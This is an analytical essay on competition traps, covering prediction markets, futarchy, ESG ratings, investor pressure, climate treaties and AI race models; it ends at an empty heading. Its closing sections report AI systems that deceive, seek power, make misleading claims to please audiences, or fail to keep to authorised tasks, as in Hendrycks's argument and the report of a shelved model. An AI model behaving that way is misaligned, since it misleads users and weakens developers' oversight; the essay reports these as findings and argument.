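Suppose a contract pays $1 if a chemical turns out to have harmed people, and the answer takes 33 years to come out, the time between DuPont's decision in 1984 and its largest settlement. If savings earn 4 per cent a year, even a trader who is certain of the harm should pay no more than 27 cents for the contract. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that the chemical was probably safe.

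*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the newsletter of the forecasting site Manifold, raises the same problem for forecasts only a few years ahead. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying interest on the money traders have staked as a remedy. This should remove most of the distortion if traders trust that the market will still exist in 33 years.

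Well-informed traders also need somebody to bet against, since their winnings come from other people's losses. Elections attract plenty of people who bet for fun, but a market on an oil company's emissions probably wouldn't, so somebody would have to subsidise it. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets*, regard the information in prices as prediction markets' main benefit to society. Businesses seeking to insure themselves against risks would be a natural source of money, but they note that there has been too little trading for businesses to use these markets that way.

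Prediction markets have a good record on short, well-defined questions. Election-eve forecasts from the Iowa Electronic Markets have been wrong by an average of 1.33 percentage points. Prediction markets seem less accurate on whether people will meet goals they have announced for themselves, which is worrying for a system that would have to judge companies' promises. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that final prices in thousands of play-money markets on such goals overstated the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

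A company whose suppliers depended on its score would also have a strong motive to bet on itself. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold to test whether prices could be manipulated, and the effect was still visible 60 days later. Hanson has long argued that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. That is probably right in the long run, but BigOil could treat the losses as an advertising expense.

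### Forecasts and causes

A supplier deciding whether to drop a customer needs to know what effect that would have. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that bets of the kind Hanson proposes can't show this, because they measure what is correlated with a decision, not what it causes. Suppose traders forecast deaths at an oil company if it installs a new safety system. Companies may install such systems when they know of a danger that outsiders don't, so traders could sensibly expect more deaths with the system than without it. Installing the system would then worsen the company's score, even if it saved lives.

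Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. In one of Dynomight's examples, people bet on two coins, and only the coin with the higher price is tossed. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, with a 59 per cent chance that this is heads. Coin A is the slightly better choice, but a bet on B is worth more if people may learn which way B lands before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, coin A will be tossed instead and bets on B will be refunded. When a Manifold user ran this as a real market, the price of coin B rose to about 90 per cent.

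In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are biased, but only if new information arrives after traders set the price and before anyone makes the decision. He would let people with inside information trade, and announce the timing of a decision just before making it. That seems workable for a parliament voting on a bill, but it is much harder for a reputational market, because thousands of suppliers and investors would act on the scores at different times.

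*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies fail even for a single decision. In its main example, a market decides whether to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but traders may believe that only a thriving country would approve one. They then expect welfare to be high if the statue is approved, so the market approves it. This could happen, but the essay doesn't show how often traders would share such a belief.

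The paper admits that its evidence from a real company is weak. Ford once ran internal betting markets on which new car features would interest customers if it tested them, and the prices of unpopular features were far too high. Employees may have assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. Ford may also have cancelled the bets on features it never showed to customers, so people would have lost nothing by overpaying for them.

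### Experiments with futarchy

The most informative trial so far took place in 2025 at Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains. It wanted to give grants to projects that would attract more deposits to its network. A futarchy market and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

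After 84 days, deposits at the market's five choices had grown by about $32.5 million more than at the council's. Nearly all the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market's choices included the two best performers but also the worst. Some council members complained that they had received little more than a list of names, so the council was not a fair comparison.

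The forecasts were poor. Traders expected deposits at their five choices to grow by about $239 million in total, roughly $200 million too much. They were most optimistic about the project Rocket Pool, apparently because they had misunderstood what the official measure counted, and it gained nothing under that measure. They traded with play money, so they lost no real money by exaggerating.

Optimism also examined whether the grants had caused the growth. In its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the apparent effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how fast each project had been growing before. The market may have been good at finding projects that were going to grow anyway, as we would expect if Dynomight's argument is right. But five winners are too few to be sure.

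Futarchy has spread further among organisations that run cryptocurrencies. According to a report by the investment firm Galaxy, republished by Coinlive, nine of them had made 62 decisions this way on a platform called MetaDAO. GnosisDAO's *GIP-145* approved a nine-month trial in which the market would only advise voters, with $100,000 to support trading. These organisations mostly want to raise a token's price, which anyone can look up. None of the trials tests whether a market can measure a company's harm to strangers.

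### Choosing the weights

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't produce a single score until people agreed on how much each outcome matters. Suppose a rival of BigOil emits 1 million tonnes of carbon but causes the loss of only 500 years of healthy life. With Rönn's weights, its harm score is 0.10, better than BigOil's 0.12. Swapping the two weights gives the rival 0.125 and BigOil 0.083, so BigOil looks better.

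Rönn would work out the weights from surveys, much as health economists ask how many years of healthy life people would give up to cure blindness. He admits that people's values conflict and that no method of combining them is perfect. He hopes that competing reputational markets would reach similar scores, as bookmakers reach similar odds. Rutt replied, and Rönn conceded, that bookmakers agree because gamblers can make a safe profit when odds differ, but nobody can do the same when two markets value a tonne of carbon differently.

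Surveys may also neglect the people who bear the most harm, and people who haven't been born yet can't answer them. Rönn cites a survey by Spencer Greenberg of more than 2,100 people, in which 37 per cent rated their own agency as very important but only 19 per cent said the same of reducing suffering in the world.

### What ESG ratings show

ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance issues, are the nearest thing today to Rönn's scores. Rönn thinks these ratings fail because a few agencies choose the weights arbitrarily and reward promises over results. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. At least some of Rönn's figures appear to come from this paper, but not all of them match it.

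| | Rönn | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between ESG ratings | 54% | 54% |
| Lowest correlation between two agencies | 13.9% | 38% |
| Correlation between credit ratings | 94–96% | 99% |
| Weight on greenhouse gas emissions | Refinitiv 0.002, Sustainalytics 0.048 | The same, as statistical estimates |

A company that Sustainalytics puts in its top tenth may be below average according to another rating agency. About 56 per cent of the disagreement between agencies arises because they measure the same subject differently. One agency may judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, for example, and another by how many sue. Another 38 per cent arises because the agencies cover different subjects, and only 6 per cent because they weight those subjects differently.

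Agencies disagree even about public facts. Their records of whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board have a correlation of only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found that if an agency has a favorable overall view of a company, it tends to score that company well on everything.

Rönn's surveys would therefore address the smallest part of the problem. Betting might help with measurement, since traders lose money if they let a good general impression affect a specific forecast. But traders try to predict whatever number the judge will use to settle the bet. If the judge counts resignations when lawsuits would have been a better guide, traders will accurately forecast the less useful number.

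Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for ESG ratings because it would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it. They find some useful information in the existing ratings, especially about how the ratings relate to share returns, but this is different from information about harm. Some agencies mainly assess risks to a company's own profits, which helps explain how an oil company can outscore an electric car maker.

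### Why shun a good customer?

Rönn's scores matter only if somebody acts on them. He points out that nobody can make an advanced product alone. Even a chicken sandwich took one YouTuber six months and $1,500 to make from scratch. Rönn uses the term "governance node" for a supplier, investor or worker whose refusal can stop a harmful activity. For instance, uranium suppliers could restrain makers of nuclear weapons, and makers of laboratory equipment could restrain careless biologists.

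In Rönn's main example, traders expect an imaginary company, Irresponsible AI, to enable a terrorist attack. The company needs chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and TSMC needs the machines that ASML, a Dutch company, makes for printing the most advanced chips. According to Rönn, ASML needs money from pension funds to develop its next machines. The pension funds care about their own scores, so they put pressure on ASML. ASML then puts pressure on TSMC, which stops selling chips to Irresponsible AI.

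Chips are a bottleneck, as governments have shown by restricting their export. It is less clear that companies would use the same power voluntarily. If Irresponsible AI brings TSMC $1 billion a year in profit, TSMC will drop it only if keeping it would cost more than that. ASML could threaten to stop supplying TSMC, but TSMC has little reason to believe the threat, because ASML would lose one of its largest customers by carrying it out.

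The penalty may also shrink along the chain. If each company takes on a tenth of its customer's harm score, 100 points at Irresponsible AI become 10 at TSMC, 1 at ASML and 0.1 at the pension fund. If each takes on the full score, ASML becomes responsible for nearly everything anyone does with an advanced chip, and its score depends little on its own behavior.

A model of trade gives Rönn's idea some support. In *Professionals of trust*, Lie-Panis, André and Miton ask why buyers trust a shop more than the fisher who supplied it. Suppose a seller charges $11 for a product that costs $10 to make properly, and one new buyer arrives each year. Cheating saves the seller $10 now, but later buyers hear about it and stay away, so the seller loses $1 of profit every year after that. Honesty is more profitable only if the seller's discount rate is below 10 per cent.

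If a quarter as many shops handle all the trade, each one meets four times as many buyers. With the same ratio of profit to cost, a shop stays honest at any discount rate up to 40 per cent. In general, the highest rate at which a shop stays honest is:

(*n*ₛ/*n*ᵢ) × *λ* × (profit per sale / cost of checking quality)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of suppliers, *n*ᵢ is the number of shops or other intermediaries, and *λ* is how often buyers come to each supplier. A few large companies, such as TSMC and ASML, can be easier to trust than many small ones because each has more business to lose.

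However, the buyers in this model punish a shop because it cheated them. Irresponsible AI's customers may be delighted with its product, while the people it endangers buy nothing from TSMC or ASML. Lie-Panis and colleagues also leave out market power, a serious omission for Rönn's purpose, because customers can leave a dishonest fish shop but no other company sells a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

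Under Rönn's rule, dealing with an outcast lowers your own score. This is a clever answer to the problem that punishers bear a burden while others benefit, because once everyone follows the rule, anyone who refuses to punish also loses standing. But if nobody follows it, ignoring the scores is safe, so the system needs a large group that cares about them from the start. Rönn hopes pension funds will be that group.

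Such a rule can also enforce almost any behavior. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A majority could use reputational markets to cut off a polluter, but it could also use them to cut off an unpopular newspaper.

### Selling shares and voting them

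Rönn says pension funds in rich countries manage $51 trillion, probably about half the world's total. But selling a company's shares doesn't take money out of the company, because another investor buys them. The sale hurts the company only if the share price falls enough to make raising new money more expensive.

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), estimated how much more expensive. The answer depends on how much of the world's wealth shuns the companies, how large a part of the market they are, and how closely their shares move with everyone else's. A standard calculation of this kind gives:

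rise in required return = *R* × *g*/(1 − *g*) × *w* × (1 − *ρ*²)

*R* is the extra return that investors want from shares over safe bonds, *g* is the share of wealth that shuns the companies, *w* is their share of the market and *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. The formula assumes that their shares are about as volatile as the market. With *R* at 6 per cent, *w* at 10 per cent and *ρ* at 0.9, the results are:

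| Share of wealth that shuns the companies | Rise in the return they must offer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.11 percentage points |
| 90% | 1.03 percentage points |

Even if investors with half the world's wealth sold their shares, a company that had to offer investors a 10 per cent return would have to offer 10.11 per cent, which would make few projects unprofitable. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies whose ESG status had changed, and could not detect any effect on their cost of capital.

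Refusing to lend may work better. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée studied banks that stopped financing coal, and found that coal companies which had relied on them borrowed less and were more likely to close power stations. Replacing a bank that refuses to lend is harder than replacing a shareholder who sells. This supports Rönn's argument where there are few lenders. But ASML is very profitable and has bought back its own shares, so it hardly depends on pension funds for new money.

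Investors can also keep their shares and vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared voting with selling in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a clean process would cost a factory $2 million and prevent $5 million of harm. Someone with a millionth of the shares loses $2 if the clean process wins the vote. She should vote for it if she would give up $2 to make other people $3 million better off, and most people probably would. If she sells her shares instead, somebody who cares less may buy them and vote for the dirty process.

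In their model, voting produces the best result for society if most shareholders care at least a little about others and own only a small part of each company. If most are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective, though neither strategy usually achieves the best result. Voting is a more promising use of pension funds than Rönn's chain of sanctions, because nobody has to give up a good customer. But it can't change how private or state-owned companies behave, and these may take business from listed companies whose shareholders vote for better behavior.

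Shareholders have occasionally overruled a large company's management. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on its board with the support of the largest asset managers. But most people own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf and may have other interests. Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder in the United States. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals, so companies can now usually decide for themselves whether to exclude one, at the risk of a lawsuit.

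### The retreat since 2025

Rönn relies on promises that large investors had already made. He says investors with 90 per cent of the world's professionally managed assets have signed the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment, mainly because of pension funds. Signing commits an investor to take ESG issues into account, which is a much weaker commitment than refusing to deal with particular companies.

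Groups that asked for more have fared badly. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025. HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in the summer of 2025, and in October the remaining members voted to end it as a membership organisation. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar group for asset managers in January 2025. That group suspended its work within days, and later said it would return with a weaker commitment that no longer mentioned reaching net zero by 2050. The insurers' alliance had already closed in 2024.

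The banks' alliance may have achieved little before it collapsed. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut their lending to polluting industries more than other banks had.

Political pressure contributed to the departures. In 2021 Texas passed a law against state investment in financial companies it judged to be boycotting oil and gas, and in 2024 its school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. Later that year Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to restrict the supply of coal. A large customer can therefore punish companies for showing restraint, using the same chain through which Rönn wants to punish harm. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to shun a customer may be an illegal boycott.

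The European Union has also weakened its disclosure rules. It had planned to make about 50,000 companies report on their effects on people and the environment. In December 2025 its governments and parliament agreed to limit this to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in yearly sales, which exempts the great majority. A related law, which makes companies look for abuses among their suppliers, will now cover only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in yearly sales, and it no longer requires them to have a climate plan.

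These cuts affect the part of Rönn's proposal that already exists. Companies that report their Scope 3 emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers, have a reason to ask suppliers for data and press them to pollute less. Rönn says that clients of his company Normative have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to join its carbon network since late 2023. This shows that companies can pass the request along a supply chain, but not that suppliers' emissions have fallen. Under the new European rules, a smaller supplier can refuse to give a large customer more information than a voluntary standard covers.

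The SEC left Scope 3 emissions out of its 2024 climate rule, and in 2025 it stopped defending the rule in court. California went further with a 2023 law that requires companies with more than $1 billion in sales to report these emissions starting in 2027 if they do business in the state. Such a rule gives a reputational market figures it can use to settle bets, and a company can't avoid the rule by finding a less demanding investor.

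## Races between states and between AI companies

California can make a company report its emissions because the company wants to do business there, but nobody has that kind of power over sovereign states. A country that breaks a treaty can refuse to appear before the International Court of Justice, and if the court rules against it anyway, no police force will enforce the ruling. States in a Darwinian trap therefore need an agreement that each of them benefits from keeping.

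### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much such agreements can achieve. In his simplest model, identical countries each choose an amount *q* of pollution to cut, and each country's net benefit is:

*wQ* − *cq*²/2

Here *Q* is the total that all countries cut, *w* is the benefit to each country of one unit cut, and *c* sets how fast the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts *w/c*. In a treaty of *k* countries, each takes account of the others' benefits as well as its own, so it cuts *k* times as much. Any country may join or leave.

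A country that leaves goes back to cutting *w/c*, and the remaining members each cut a little less because they have one partner fewer. Measured in units of *w*²/*c*, the leaver loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits and saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if:

2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

This holds only if *k* is 3 or less, regardless of the costs, the benefits or the number of countries. Barrett's report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives an example with ten countries.

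| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries sign, one that leaves earns 32,600 instead of 20,000. The three-country treaty that survives achieves 12 per cent of the possible gain. In a world of 200 countries, it would achieve about 0.03 per cent.

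Dealing with one another year after year helps countries sustain a treaty only if their threats to punish cheating are believable. In theory, a threat to end all cooperation for ever after a single breach would sustain the full treaty among any number of countries, provided they discount the future by no more than 100 per cent from one round to the next, a condition even very impatient governments could meet. But the threat isn't believable, because once a country had cheated, all of them would do better to forgive and start again. Barrett (1999) allowed only punishments that countries would really carry out, and found that a treaty among 200 or so countries can hold only when the gains from cooperating are small, so a treaty that nearly every country has signed may require very little of them.

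The limit of three members depends on the model's details. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad showed in 2016 that a large treaty can last if countries also choose its length and invest in clean technology. If one country stays out, the others can sign a short treaty and wait for that country to join, which makes staying out less attractive. But their result depends on making a free-rider worse off.

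### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 hardly slowed the growth of greenhouse gas emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the difference to how governments wrote the two treaties.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | Every country, with more time for poorer ones | Rich and formerly communist countries |
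| How long the cuts last | Permanently | Five years, 2008 to 2012 |
| What the limits cover | Production and consumption | Emissions at home |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund pays their extra costs | Payment for individual projects |
| Penalty for staying out | Members stop trading the chemicals, and products containing them, with outsiders | None |

The trade ban met the requirement in Barrett's model by making it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Members never needed to impose the ban, but they had a reason to do so, because without it production would have moved to countries that hadn't signed.

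Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but it could refuse to join that period unless the others gave it a generous limit. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were 25 per cent above it, and in 2011 Canada announced it was leaving. The 36 countries that took part to the end all complied, nine of them only by buying permits. Compliance was easy partly because Russia and its neighbours had large surpluses of permits to sell after their heavy industry collapsed.

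Montreal also addressed an easier problem. Damage to the ozone layer causes skin cancer, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals, including DuPont, were well placed to sell the new ones. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that a trade ban would have made Kyoto succeed, but Montreal does show that nearly every country can keep a demanding agreement without a world government.

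The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Rönn told Clearer Thinking that all countries have since agreed to phase out fossil fuels, though the wording they adopted in 2023 was only "transitioning away" from them. He thinks such promises still help by steering investment towards clean technology. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

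### Climate clubs and the border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Suppose joining would cost a country $3 billion a year, and it sells the members $200 billion of goods a year. If its exporters have to absorb a tariff of 2 per cent, staying out costs $4 billion a year, so it joins.

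Nordhaus calculated that small tariffs on non-members would bring nearly every region into a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but that even a 10 per cent tariff wouldn't at $100. This is because, under Barrett's cost formula, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the carbon price, so quadrupling the price makes membership sixteen times as expensive.

The European Union's border charge is a milder measure. Since January 2026, importers of iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing them. They will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. European producers still receive most of their permits free, so the charge starts low and reaches its full level only in 2034.

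The charge gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. Suppose a permit costs €75 and making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €150 for that steel. If the exporting country already charges €20 for each tonne of carbon, the importer owes €110 and the other €40 goes to that country's government. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, partly because of the European charge.

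Barrett pointed out in 2008 that such a charge stops foreign producers from undercutting domestic ones but leaves countries with an incentive to free-ride. A country can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The carbon emitted in making a particular product is also hard to measure. Nordhaus's tariff avoids both difficulties because it applies to every product, but countries are more likely to see it as coercion and retaliate. Russia has challenged even the European charge at the World Trade Organization.

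### Do countries compete by lowering their standards?

Good evidence supports Rönn's example of small countries that cut taxes to attract capital. The average corporate tax rate among the countries the OECD tracks fell from about 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. But corporate tax revenue did not fall as a share of the economy, partly because governments closed loopholes and profits grew.

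Something similar seems to happen with workers' rights. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to weaken its own. The effect was clearer in how governments enforced the law than in the law itself, so comparing statutes would miss much of it.

The evidence on pollution is more mixed. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that the American industries whose pollution costs rose most also saw the largest growth in net imports from Canada and Mexico, which gives governments a motive to be lenient. But David Konisky found in 2007 that although American states adjusted their enforcement in response to competing states, there was no general decline in enforcement. Strict standards can also spread. Carmakers that want to sell in California have to meet its emission limits, and once they have designed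 a cleaner car, they have less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect.

The difference probably depends on what can move to another country. A company can shift its profits abroad on paper, while a cement works has to stay fairly near its customers.

Tax competition also has a remedy that largely enforces itself. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. If one country charges only 5 per cent, others may collect the missing 10, so that country gains little by undercutting them. This works as long as no country is strong enough to opt out. In January 2026, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the participants agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main rules.

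### No rival planet

Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2023 that human evolution has prepared us badly for global problems. Over the past 100,000 years, groups with better tools and institutions for exploiting their surroundings have grown, and other groups have copied them or been displaced. Cooperation spread because groups competed. Humanity as a whole has no competitor, so selection between groups can't favour a global group that protects its climate. Countries also still compete for resources, which works against protecting the climate.

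Price's equation supports this argument as far as selection goes. But negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol deliberately, so global cooperation doesn't have to evolve through competition between planets. The argument gives a reason to expect global cooperation to be rare and slow, but not to think it impossible.

### Bostrom's single power

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is more pessimistic about uncontrolled competition. He imagines that people learn to copy their minds into computers. In his first scenario, these uploaded minds hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their deciding, because minds that do these things themselves are less efficient. The result could be a rich and sophisticated economy with nobody conscious left in it. In the second, the workers are conscious, but humour, art and friendship disappear because they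 no longer give anyone a competitive advantage, and only drudgery is left.

He aims to show that past progress doesn't guarantee future progress, without predicting either outcome. Incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, which depends on people wanting fewer children than they could have. Minds that could copy themselves in days might soon use up any surplus.

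A government could tax the outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth having. Bostrom thinks one country couldn't keep this up, because it would fall behind countries that cared only about output, and selection would then act between states. A country that foresaw this might give up its policy at once. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. He defines the term broadly, to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

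How urgent this is depends on how fast the competitors grow. If a group with 1 per cent of the world's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and everyone else by 4 per cent, it needs about 480 years to catch up, which leaves a lot of time for a political response. If the group's wealth doubles every 10 days and everyone else's every 12, it needs about 13 months.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Rönn fears this most. He cites Bostrom's later thought experiment, the High-Tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch anyone who behaves suspiciously. Rönn offers his reputational markets as the alternative.

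The two men may disagree less than they appear to. If a reputational market could cut off any organisation in the world, it would come close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, and it could become oppressive too. A market without that power would not stop the competition that worries Bostrom. Spreading the power among many companies has the advantage of making it harder for one person to seize, but it doesn't reduce that power.

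### Competitors who like the race

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. The first occurs in an arms race, where both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so an agreement could make both better off. The second arises when one side does not want an agreement.

Carlsmith imagines what he calls a "locust", a being that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, competing for galaxies with people who want to build something worthwhile. If burning a whole galaxy would get a competitor to the next one 1 per cent sooner, the locust will burn it and the people won't. A treaty wouldn't help, because the locust is getting what it wants. This isn't a Darwinian trap by the usual definition, because the winner is not worse off.

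Good values could be a handicap in less exotic ways, since some people refuse to lie or exploit others, want to think before they act, or have frail human bodies to protect. The obvious answer is to stop locust-like beings from emerging or growing powerful. Carlsmith finds that frightening too, because it could require close control over what anyone may create, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it.

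He also admits that he doesn't know how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if intelligence brings consciousness, their world might contain something of value. They also might not win. One reader put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, in which case people could keep what they already held. Nobody has evidence on any of this, so the distinction is more useful than the forecast. A treaty can end a race when every competitor would like to stop, but not when one of them likes racing.

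### A model of the race to build AI

Rönn told Clearer Thinking that AI is a more pressing problem than climate change because it could set off many arms races at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

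A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. On the other side, it has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the two balance:

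*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With *μ* at 1, so that the largest possible gap in skill counts for as much as abandoning all precautions, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
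| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

Things get worse when teams know where they stand in the race, because they can then tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking risks.

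This is a Darwinian trap in the full sense, and impatience plays no part in it. Two hostile teams with no information each have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, whereas each would have a 50 per cent chance if both took full precautions.

The percentages mean little in themselves because nobody has measured *μ* or *e*. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, in which safety only slows a team down. Real AI companies release one system after another, and customers may leave a company whose products misbehave.

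### Bred or wild?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will also shape the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that they already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, new versions inherit from old ones, and the successful ones survive in the market. He expects companies and armies to hand over more decisions to whichever systems work best, and he expects those systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morals.

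The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but most are friendly because people don't let vicious dogs breed. Developers likewise choose which AI systems to continue and try to remove behaviour that upsets users. Fierce competition between companies needn't make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become very safe because passengers insist on it.

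Their distinction is a good one, but breeding protects people only from traits that the breeder notices and objects to. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A poultry breeder who picks the best individual layers may get hens that peck their cage-mates to death, and in *Moloch's Bargain* the models that pleased their audience made more misleading claims. The comparison with airlines is also weak, because in most plane crashes the people killed are passengers, while a dangerous AI system may harm people who were never its customers.

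Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect selfishness to evolve if people ever let very intelligent systems compete and copy themselves without supervision. They disagree with him mainly about whether competition will push companies into giving up control.

### What AI companies do

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of them signed that year's open letter asking for a six-month pause. On Clearer Thinking, Rönn explained this by saying that a company that pauses loses money and talent to the others, and that people at each company tell themselves theirs ought to win. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company less than four months later.

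Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic had promised to hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

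A company may excuse lowering its safety standards by saying that someone else will do it anyway, and it may be right. But if every company's standards depend on those of its least careful rival, one careless release can lower them all. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

Evidence on the other side includes a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

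OpenAI held back a model in the middle of a race, although it had planned to release it the next month. The simplest version of Rönn's argument wouldn't predict this, and Boudry and Friederich's account fits it better. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. It lost little time, too, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026). A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that served its users perfectly and endangered only other people.

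### Controls on chips

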